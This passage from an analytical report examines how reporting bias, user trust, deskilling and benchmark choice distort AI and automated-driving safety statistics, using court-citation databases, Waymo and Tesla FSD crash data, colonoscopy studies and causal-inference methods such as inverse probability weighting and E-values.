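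| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Charlotin's federal count is only about 12% higher than Westlaw's, but his state count is more than twice as high. If AI-drafted filings shifted from federal to state courts, Westlaw's total could fall even if people cited invented cases just as often.

### How attention affects incident databases

Charlotin searches for one kind of failure, while general databases try to cover all kinds and depend heavily on the news. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three public databases and found 9,001 AI incidents since 2016. They compared 1,901 of these with filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them there, so the public record depends mostly on journalists, researchers and volunteers.

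News outlets favour sudden and dramatic harm, especially in English-speaking countries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that databases built from news reports under-represent harm that is gradual or spread across many people. The number of cases behind each entry also varies. When they searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but they estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of those entries described individual people, so almost the whole estimate came from the other six, which reported safety tests or described many users at once.

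Media attention can bias a trend in either direction. When a technology is new and controversial, reporters look for its failures, so incidents appear to grow along with use. Once people are used to it, the same failure may no longer be news. A tool that people have come to trust could then seem to become safer because fewer of its failures are reported.

Drug safety researchers have looked for a similar pattern. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber observed that reports of side effects from new anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of the drugs' second year on the market and then declined, although doctors did not prescribe them less. In 2004, Hartnell and Wilson found this pattern, known as the *Weber effect*, again in American reports on the same type of drug. But in 2014, Hoffman and colleagues reported that most of the 62 drugs they examined, all approved in the United States between 2006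 and 2010, did not follow it. Reporting does change with a product's age, but analysts can't assume that it always peaks after two years, for drugs or for AI.

### Comparing incidents with usage

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), who want to make AI insurable, tried in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* to measure AI incidents relative to use, as road deaths are measured per mile driven. They built one index of incidents and another of usage, and set both to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts double.

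By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. To test this, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one or two data sources removed at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. They conclude that usage is growing much faster than incidents and suggest that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use.

The first conclusion is much stronger than the second. The ratio depends on how often AI does harm and on what share of the harm gets recorded. If that share fell from 10% to 2%, the ratio would fall by 80% with no change in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of media attention in the AI Incident Database. Removing data sources shows that the result doesn't depend on any one of them, but it can't reveal a bias they share.

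The sources also measure different things. Banned accounts may represent harm that a company prevented, and a company that looks harder for abuse will find more of it. Newer models process far more text per answer, so measured usage can rise without people giving AI more tasks. In the only comparison within a single company, the ratio of enforcement to usage changed much less. OpenAI's enforcement figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%.

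Fabricated court citations give the opposite result. American cases in Charlotin's database rose 48-fold, from 11 in 2023 to 524 in 2025, while the usage index rose 19-fold. Dividing the first increase by the second would make AI look about two and a half times as dangerous per unit of use. That figure is no more trustworthy than the 80% fall, since general AI usage is a poor measure of how many court filings people draft with AI.

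## How the effects feed back on each other over time

Users who come to trust a tool may check it less, notice fewer of its failures, and so trust it even more. A small model shows how much of an improvement this loop could hide.

### A model of trust and checking

The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real tool. It assumes that the task mix stays the same. The tool's true failure rate is *f*, the rate that users perceive is *q*, and the share of failures they catch is *c*. Users check more carefully when they expect more failures:

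**c = q / (q + 0.02)**

Users who think the tool fails 2% of the time catch half of its failures, while those who think it fails 18% of the time catch 90%.

They notice every failure they catch. They also learn about one in ten of the failures they miss, for example because a customer complains. Their estimate settles when it equals the rate of failures they notice:

**q = f × (0.1 + 0.9c)**

The harm rate is *f* × (1 − *c*). Solving the equations for four tools gives these results:

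| True failure rate | Perceived failure rate | Share caught | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.24% | 80% | 1.95% |
| 5% | 3.30% | 62% | 1.89% |
| 2% | 0.63% | 24% | 1.52% |
| 1% | 0.17% | 8% | 0.92% |

Halving the failure rate from 10% to 5% reduces harm by only about 3%, because users check less, which cancels 93% of the gain. An analyst who saw only the incident rate would probably conclude that the new version was no better. Halving the failure rate from 2% to 1% reduces harm by 39%, because users have almost stopped checking by then and can't cut back much further.

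The result also depends on when someone measures it, because trust takes time to adjust. Just after the improvement from 10% to 5%, users still catch 80% of failures and the harm rate drops to 0.98%. It then climbs back to 1.89% as they relax. An early study would find that the update halved the harm, and a later one would find almost no change.

A tool that gets worse has the opposite effect. Suppose a tool's failure rate rises from 1% to 5%. Its users catch only 8% of failures, so harm rises to 4.6% of tasks before they become more careful. At first they notice failures on only 0.85% of tasks, so even users who pay attention to the new failures would think the tool was more than 99% reliable.

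### How less checking hides failures

Users notice 82% of the tool's failures when it fails 10% of the time, but only 17% when it fails 1% of the time. The rate of noticed failures therefore falls from 8.2% to 0.17%, so a tenfold improvement looks like an almost fiftyfold one.

The first improvement has so little effect mainly because users check less as the failure rate falls. Even if they knew the true rate, halving it from 10% to 5% would reduce harm by 14%, instead of the 50% expected if they kept checking as much. Hidden failures lower the reduction further, to 3%. Hidden failures matter more for better tools. At a true failure rate of 2%, users who knew the rate would catch half of the failures, and harm would be 1% instead of 1.52%.

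News of missed failures limits this feedback loop. If users learned only from the failures they caught, the harm rate would settle at exactly 2% for every tool that failed more than 2% of the time. Any improvement that left a tool's failure rate above 2% would lead users to check just enough less to cancel it. With a tool that failed 2% of the time or less, users would eventually stop checking, because they would catch too few failures to justify it.

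### After a publicised accident

Suppose a tool fails 2% of the time, and news of an accident convinces its users that it fails 5% of the time. They then catch 71% of its failures instead of 24%, and the harm rate falls from 1.52% to 0.57%. If half of them also stop using the tool, the total number of incidents falls by 81%, even though the tool hasn't changed.

The drop is temporary because the remaining users now notice failures on about 1.5% of tasks, far fewer than they feared, and gradually relax until the harm rate is back where it started. In the pasteurisation plant experiments, trust recovered only partly after a fault, so real users might not relax completely.

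A developer that released a safety update just after the accident could wrongly take credit for the drop. A regulator that issued a warning might deserve some credit if the warning made people check the tool's output.

The recorded rate could still rise, because courts and journalists tend to look harder for failures after an accident. If the share of incidents they record grew more than 2.7-fold, recorded incidents per task would rise even though actual harm per task fell.

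### Which assumptions matter most

The effect of improving a tool depends mainly on how strongly users' checking responds to its perceived reliability. If users catch 80% of failures however reliable they think the tool is, halving the failure rate halves the harm. If they check much less as the tool seems more reliable, an improvement can increase harm. For example, suppose users know the true failure rate, *f*, and catch a fraction *f*² / (*f*² + 0.02²) of failures. Reducing failures from 10% to 5% then raises the harm rate from 0.38% to 0.69%.

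The experiments on checking don't settle which curve is realistic. Dell'Acqua's recruiters gained nothing from a more accurate AI, which fits a large drop in checking as reliability rises. In the flight simulator, people caught about the same share of failures at two different levels of constant reliability, which fits a small drop. The model also assumes that all failures are equally easy to catch and that all users are alike. If some users always check and others never do, as in the study by Yazan and colleagues, the average catch rate would change less.

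Risk models often leave out this feedback. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure does harm, and the average severity of that harm. They assume that an organisation can reduce either probability without affecting the other, so halving the probability of failure halves the expected loss.

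The assumption is reasonable for their main example, the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software error. They calculate a 90% chance that a failure did harm, so there was little human checking to lose. It is much less safe to make the same assumption for a tool whose users catch most of its failures.

### Evidence that people offset safety gains

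Economists have long studied whether people take more risks when their equipment is safer, which they call *offsetting behaviour*. The offset is full if it cancels the whole expected safety gain, and partial if it cancels only some of it.

Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, argued that riskier driving fully offset the benefit of the safety devices that US law required in cars from the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman used the trend from before the rules to predict later deaths, and found that the rules had not reduced the total. His time-series data suggested that deaths fell among people in cars but rose among pedestrians, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks.

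Critics objected that a national death count includes deaths on vehicles the rules didn't cover, such as motorcycles. Crandall and Graham (1984) found signs of offsetting in later data, but concluded that the devices' direct benefit was much larger. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied seat-belt laws and found that wearing belts saved lives inside cars, with no significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and others outside them.

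In a Munich trial, a taxi company fitted some of its taxis with anti-lock brakes and left otherwise identical taxis without them (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994). Over three years and 747 accidents, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Riskier driving therefore seems to have offset about all of the brakes' safety benefit.

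However, this was one company, and its drivers may have had more to gain from speed than most people. The company's accident rate fell sharply after it made drivers pay part of the repair costs, which suggests the offset depends on incentives as well as equipment. Kahane and Dang (2009) estimated that, for American cars in general, anti-lock brakes reduced involvement in non-fatal crashes by 6% and had almost no net effect on fatal ones.

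Drivers who choose safer equipment may already be more careful. To account for this, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) modelled who acquired airbags and anti-lock brakes together with who crashed. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have the devices, so a simple comparison would have attributed some of the effect of their caution to the equipment. After accounting for that choice, the researchers found no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips. This is consistent with drivers offsetting the whole benefit but doesn't prove that they did, since a moderate benefit could also fail to reach significance. Airbags don't prevent collisions, so only the injury result is informative about them.

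The evidence of offsetting is stronger for anti-lock brakes than for seat belts, perhaps because drivers can feel that the brakes work and can use them to save time, whereas a seat belt changes little about the drive until there is a crash. AI tools are more like brakes, because users see that the output is usually right and save time by not checking it.

### How reliance changes the human baseline

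Developers often compare an AI tool with people who work without it. If using the tool makes people worse at working alone, the tool will look better in that comparison even if it hasn't improved.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and as part of a trial they switched it on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study measured how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the AI was introduced and about three months afterwards.

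| Period | AI switched on? | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Whether AI appears to help therefore depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the same doctors achieved before they had used it. Chance could explain either difference, but Budzyń and colleagues argue that the same problem may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in randomised trials, if doctors in the unaided group had become used to working with it. Random assignment of patients doesn't prevent this when the same doctors treat both groups.

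The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists. The clinics did nearly twice as many of the study's colonoscopies after the AI arrived as before, which may have changed the workload or the kind of patient. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the decline, but the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Detection also fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, which could be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, so the decline may have been mostly in less dangerous growths.

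In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the study has since been corrected to restore an omitted variable.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a growth. They may have paid less attention on days without AI. In a reply to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They call this "skill reallocation" and say it becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when AI is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals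 measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. In their response, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for more rigorous trials.

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment.

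The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once AI is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention better than lost skill. But their measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm. The less experienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

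Other evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the one from Poland. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

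Comparisons of the same people with and without an AI tool are especially vulnerable to this effect. For example, comparing the same owners' crash rates with and without FSD removes differences between owners. But if regular use of FSD made those owners worse at driving by hand, their manual crash rate would rise and FSD would look safer.

### The reliability paradox

A more reliable AI may also give people fewer chances to keep up the skills they need when it fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) derives this from a model of a worker who is less productive than the AI. In that model, the AI fails when it can't do a task and the worker has to do it alone, so its failures are visible, unlike many in the feedback model.

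Let *π* be the share of the time that the AI fails and *h* the share of the work in which the firm keeps the worker involved. Workers lose skill at a rate proportional to *γ*(1 − *h*), because the AI does the rest of the work for them. They gain skill at a rate proportional to *φπh*, because they practise when the AI fails. Here *γ* and *φ* measure how fast people forget and learn. Skill stays constant when the two rates are equal, which requires:

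**h = γ / (φπ + γ)**

As the AI's failure rate *π* falls, the share of work in which workers must stay involved, *h*, rises. With the values of *γ* and *φ* from one of the paper's examples, that share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% if it fails 5% of the time.

As AI tools become more reliable, workers need more involvement to stay skilled. But if they can't change employers, the firm involves them less, because it expects fewer failures and so has less reason to pay for their practice. If workers can leave for jobs that teach them more, greater reliability may raise or lower their involvement.

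The paradox depends on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. Bauer relaxes this assumption by supposing that they also learn from checking correct output. The required involvement still rises as the AI becomes more reliable, unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as dealing with a failure. But the required level can be much lower. In his rough calculation for radiology, it falls from 92% to 67% if checking a correct answer teaches half as much as dealing with a failure.

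Lost skill could stay hidden from incident statistics for a long time, because the data would give no warning of it while the automated checker works. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates organisations in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. An organisation with a weak checker keeps its staff in practice, and detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a strong checker, the organisation gives up routine practice, and detection drops from 99.3% to 21.5% when the checker first fails.

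The stronger checker is still better on average. Over a long simulated history, including interruptions, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. The organisations in the simulation foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of missed errors, so complacency doesn't explain the result. Cutting back on practice is the better choice for them overall, even though it leaves them poorly prepared for an interruption.

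Aviation provides some evidence that people need recent practice. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flight practice was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a manual approach than total flight experience. The US aviation regulator began encouraging airlines to include more manual flying in 2013. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

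## Adjusting observed rates for how a tool is used

Analysts often have to work with crash reports, mileage and usage logs collected for other purposes. They can correct these data for where people use a tool, and sometimes for who uses it and when. Each correction requires an assumption, which is easier to defend when correcting for the roads a car drives on than for what its driver believes.

### Matching human crash rates to Waymo's routes

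Growing trust in Tesla's FSD can change which parts of a trip the software drives and lower the share of its mistakes that the driver catches. Neither can happen with Waymo's robotaxis, which operate in several American cities. They have no human driver to check the software, and passengers can't take over at a difficult junction.

But passengers still choose their trips, and Waymo chooses where it offers them. In San Francisco, Waymo did its early testing in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, its cars drove more in dense areas, and the human crash rate for the places they served rose to over 30% above the county average (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*). A comparison with the county average would have made Waymo look too safe at first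 and too dangerous later, even if its software had stayed the same.

Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to match where its cars drive. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police.

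By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The table gives the number of crashes with any reported injury per million miles.

| Location | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
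| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark. The human crash rate is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is only a fifth higher there. If Waymo had compared its overall rate with the Phoenix benchmark, the reduction would have been 66% instead of 82%. Leaving out the allowance for unreported crashes would lower the 82% figure to about 74%.

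The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, so IIHS kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These were 22% of the 736 crashes it examined.

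Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to the company's own figure. Its rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. These city figures are imprecise because there were only 64 driverless Waymo crashes in total. The San Francisco reduction may also be understated if the human rate doesn't account for the dangerous areas Waymo serves. Raising that rate by 30% would increase the reduction from 35% to 50%.

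Matching by place assumes that human miles and Waymo miles in the same area are equally dangerous apart from the driver. But crash rates are generally higher late at night, and Waymo's mileage data for human drivers are annual averages that can't be split by time of day. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

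According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Newer cars explain little of the difference, since the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving the latest generation of cars.

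### What the RAVE checklist requires

Waymo designed its comparison to follow the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommended practices for studying automated vehicles' past crashes. According to Lin and colleagues, researchers following the checklist should use matching definitions of crashes and exposure for both groups, and account for geography, road type, operating conditions and the conditions the system is designed for.

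Mismatched units alone can make a fleet's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to human drivers. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. If it were compared with the 1.9 figure, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash about 1.8 times as often.

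The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles between crashes. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both drive 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

The checklist's lead author, John Scanlon, works for Waymo, so the company helped set the standard it says its studies meet. But outsiders can check the calculations, because Waymo publishes its mileage by area and identifies the crashes it counts. Scanlon and colleagues say they know of no other robotaxi company that does this.

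A matched benchmark also measures safety only relative to the group it covers. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The results show that Waymo's cars are safer than current drivers overall, but not whether they are safer than a careful driver.

### Negative controls

Owners choose whether to buy a driver-assistance system and when to switch it on. A *negative control*, a situation in which the system should make little or no difference, can help reveal hidden differences between owners. If cars with the system still crash less in that situation, something else probably explains at least part of the gap.

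*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) used this approach for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019. Some had ProPILOT Assist, which steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver supervises. The study compared their police-reported crashes per mile with those of Rogues that had only crash avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes per mile for cars with ProPILOT Assist, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

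| Crash type | Limited-access highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

On their own, the highway figures suggest the system prevents about a quarter of these crashes. But the difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use such systems and where ProPILOT Assist can keep the car in its lane only when it is following another vehicle.

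Better headlights may explain part of this. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them, according to IIHS (2024), and the difference in lane departures was greatest in the dark. People who pay for the optional system may also drive differently.

The amount of use is another reason to doubt the highway result. Cicchino cites a trial in which drivers had Volvo's system switched on for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. If Nissan owners used theirs for 20% of their highway miles, and those miles carried average risk, even a system that prevented every crash while it was on would lower the highway crash rate by only 20%. The observed difference in rear-end crashes was 26%, although its confidence interval includes much smaller effects.

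An analyst could divide the highway ratio by the slow-road ratio to remove the hidden difference. For rear-end crashes this gives 0.74 ÷ 0.57 = 1.30, which would mean the system made highway rear-end crashes 30% more frequent. However, a rough confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 2.0, and the calculation assumes that the hidden difference is equally large on both kinds of road.

That assumption is risky because Cicchino's mileage data don't separate highways from other roads. Suppose owners with ProPILOT Assist drove 45% of their miles on highways and other owners drove 35%. Correcting for this would change the highway ratio from 0.74 to 0.58 and the slow-road ratio from 0.57 to 0.67. The system would then seem to have a larger effect on highways than on slow roads. The control is good evidence that the highway figures can't be taken at face value, but it doesn't show that the system has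 no effect.

A related method, *induced exposure*, is meant to make up for missing mileage data. The analyst picks a type of crash that the technology shouldn't affect, such as being hit from behind, and uses its frequency to estimate how much each group drives. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes an analysis of this kind for driverless cars, but it mainly compares the mix of crash types. That comparison can include companies that don't publish their mileage, but it can't show how often their cars crash.

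Scanlon and colleagues doubt that induced exposure suits driverless cars, because software that does all the driving could affect every type of crash, including how often other vehicles hit the car from behind. For example, Waymo's cars had 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than the human benchmark and 59% fewer secondary injury crashes, which follow an earlier collision. If an analyst used front-to-rear crashes to measure how much the cars were driven, the reduction in secondary crashes would appear to be only about 20%.

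### Comparing the same user with and without the tool

People differ greatly in how much they use a tool. Cicchino cites data on General Motors' Super Cruise showing that owners of 28% of the equipped vehicles never used it. Nearly half of the rest used it for less than 10% of the distance they drove on roads where it works. If cautious drivers use such a system more, it will look safer than it is.

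In this invented example, the system has no effect on crashes, and both groups drive the same total distance.

| Drivers | Share of miles with system on | Crashes per million miles, on | Crashes per million miles, off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Both groups together | 50% | 1.6 | 3.4 |

In the combined figures, the system appears to prevent more than half of crashes, but only because cautious drivers account for most of its miles. A *within-user comparison* avoids this bias by calculating the effect separately for each person and then combining the results. Here every driver has the same crash rate with and without the system, so the apparent benefit disappears.

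Comparing each person's crash rate with and without the system removes the effect of traits that stay the same, such as age or usual caution, even if nobody has measured them. It assumes that the same person's miles with and without the system are otherwise equally dangerous. That often isn't true, because people choose when to switch it on. Suppose someone uses the system for half of their miles but always drives by hand in the rain. If a tenth of all their miles are in the rain, and rain triples the risk of a crash, their crash rate by hand will be 40% higher than with the system on, even if the system has no effect on safety.

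Cicchino notes that drivers use driver-assistance systems less on sharper curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road, which can make the systems look safer than they are. Researchers can reduce this bias by matching conditions as well as drivers. She cites a field study in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise than when driving by hand in similar conditions. Hard braking is common enough to study this way, but crashes are so rare that most drivers will have none in either mode, which leaves little to compare.

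Any loss of skill from regular use would also bias the comparison in the tool's favour.

### Weighting for trust that changes over time

Trust creates a harder problem because it both results from how people have supervised a tool and affects how they supervise it later. An analyst who ignores trust will confuse its effects with those of supervision. But if the analyst adds trust to an ordinary regression, the model compares people with equal trust, so the estimate leaves out any harm that earlier use caused by raising trust.

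Suppose 20,000 programmers use a coding agent for two months. In the first month, a coin toss decides whether each programmer approves the agent's actions by hand or lets them run automatically. Those on automatic approval notice fewer failures, so 80% of them finish the month with high trust in the agent, compared with 40% of the others.

In the second month, programmers choose for themselves whether to approve by hand or automatically. Automatic approval is chosen by 80% of those with high trust and 20% of those with low trust. Among programmers with low trust who approve by hand, 2% have an incident. Automatic approval adds 4 percentage points to that risk, and high trust adds another 4 because programmers with high trust review the finished code less carefully.

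The analyst wants to know how many more incidents there would be in the second month if everyone used automatic approval in both months than if everyone approved by hand in both. The table shows only the programmers who used the same approval method in both months.

| Approval in both months | Trust after month 1 | Programmers | Incidents | Weight | Weighted programmers | Weighted incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
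| Automatic | High | 6,400 | 640 | 1.25 | 8,000 | 800 |
| Automatic | Low | 400 | 24 | 5 | 2,000 | 120 |
| By hand | High | 800 | 48 | 5 | 4,000 | 240 |
| By hand | Low | 4,800 | 96 | 1.25 | 6,000 | 120 |

Without weights, 9.8% of programmers on automatic approval had an incident, compared with 2.6% of those approving by hand. This gap of 7.2 percentage points overstates the effect of automatic approval, because programmers with high trust were more likely to choose it. Comparing programmers with equal trust gives a gap of 4 points, which understates the effect because automatic approval also causes incidents by raising trust.

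*Inverse probability weighting* deals with both problems. It gives each person this weight:

**weight = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)**

Here *p₁* is the probability that someone with the same history would make the choice this person made in the first period, *p₂* is the same probability for the second period, and so on. The history includes their trust, use and incidents up to that point. In the example, the first month's probability is 0.5 for everyone, so the table leaves it out. Only one in five programmers with low trust chose automatic approval, so each one who did counts as five, to represent the four who didn't as well.

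After weighting, each group has the mix of trust that its own approval method would have produced if everyone had kept to it. The incident rate is 9.2% (920 out of 10,000) with automatic approval and 3.6% (360 out of 10,000) with manual approval. The gap of 5.6 points is the true effect in this example, with 4 points coming from automatic approval itself and 1.6 from the extra trust.

Adjusting for trust in a regression can cause another error if some programmers have harder work than others. Someone who has low trust despite noticing few failures may be giving the agent unusually difficult tasks. Part of any difference between that person and a programmer who has low trust after approving every action by hand would then come from the difficulty of their work. Weighting avoids this error too, as long as task difficulty affects the choice of approval method only through variables the analyst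 has recorded.

To meet this condition, the analyst has to measure everything that affects both people's choices and their later incidents, including trust. Tesla's published figures don't include what drivers believed, so nobody can use them to calculate these weights. For coding agents, logs of errors that users noticed or changes they reversed might partly stand in for trust, but repeated surveys would measure it more directly.

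The method also needs some people to make each choice at every level of trust. If nobody with low trust ever used automatic approval, the data would include no one who could represent low-trust people using it. Rare choices repeated over long periods produce extreme weights. A person who made a choice with a 20% probability in each of six months would count as 15,625 people, so a single incident could dominate the result. Analysts often cap such weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias.

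### Limits on hidden bias

When the data needed for a correction are missing, an analyst can still calculate how wrong the result could be by assigning the missing cases their most extreme possible values. The resulting limits are called *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski. Srivastava and Sah propose using them for unreported AI incidents.

Suppose the AI acted without human approval in 60% of recorded incidents, but half of all incidents go unrecorded. The real share is 30% if the AI acted without approval in none of the unrecorded incidents, and 80% if it did so in all of them. To calculate this range, an analyst needs a limit on how many incidents go unrecorded, but doesn't need to assume why they do. The range is as wide as the unrecorded share, so if only 2% of incidents were recorded, it would run from 1.2% to 99.2%, which is too wide to be of much use.

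The same reasoning applies to crash rates. On highways in 2025, FSD's rate of major collisions was 0.55 times the rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. If Tesla recorded somewhere between half and all of the collisions in each group, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1.10. FSD would have no advantage if Tesla were only 55% as likely to record an FSD collision as a manual one.

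The *E-value* measures how strong a hidden difference in conditions would have to be to explain a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is:

**E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))**

When a ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value. Tesla's highway ratio of 0.55 becomes 1.82, which gives an E-value of 1.82 + √(1.82 × 0.82), or about 3.0. To explain the whole difference, a hidden condition would have to be about three times as common in manual miles as in FSD miles and make a collision about three times as likely. If either factor were smaller, the other would have to be larger. Allowing for chance, the ratio could be as high as about 0.66, which gives an E-value of 2.4.

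Tesla says that it can't control for time of day, weather or traffic in these figures. None of them seems strong enough to explain the difference alone, even under generous assumptions:

- **Night.** Suppose a quarter of manual highway miles are at night, darkness triples the risk and nobody uses FSD after dark. Manual miles would then be 1.5 times as dangerous as FSD miles, which is less than the 1.82 required. In reality, FSD also works at night.
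- **Weather.** If a tenth of manual miles are in bad weather, with the same tripled risk and no use of FSD, the factor is only 1.2.
- **Traffic.** If heavy traffic triples the risk and makes up 40% of manual miles but 10% of FSD miles, the factor is 1.5.

In the traffic example, one association exceeds the E-value and the other roughly matches it, but together they still don't fully explain the result. The E-value is only a minimum, and a condition that reaches it may not be common enough to explain the result.

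Several conditions together could explain FSD's highway advantage. If drivers' choices about night, weather and traffic each made manual miles 22% more dangerous, and the effects multiplied, manual miles would be 1.82 times as dangerous overall. Drivers may also take over for difficult lane changes and exits. Hidden differences like these could therefore explain much of the advantage, but they could explain all of it only if drivers strongly avoided using FSD in several kinds of difficult conditions.

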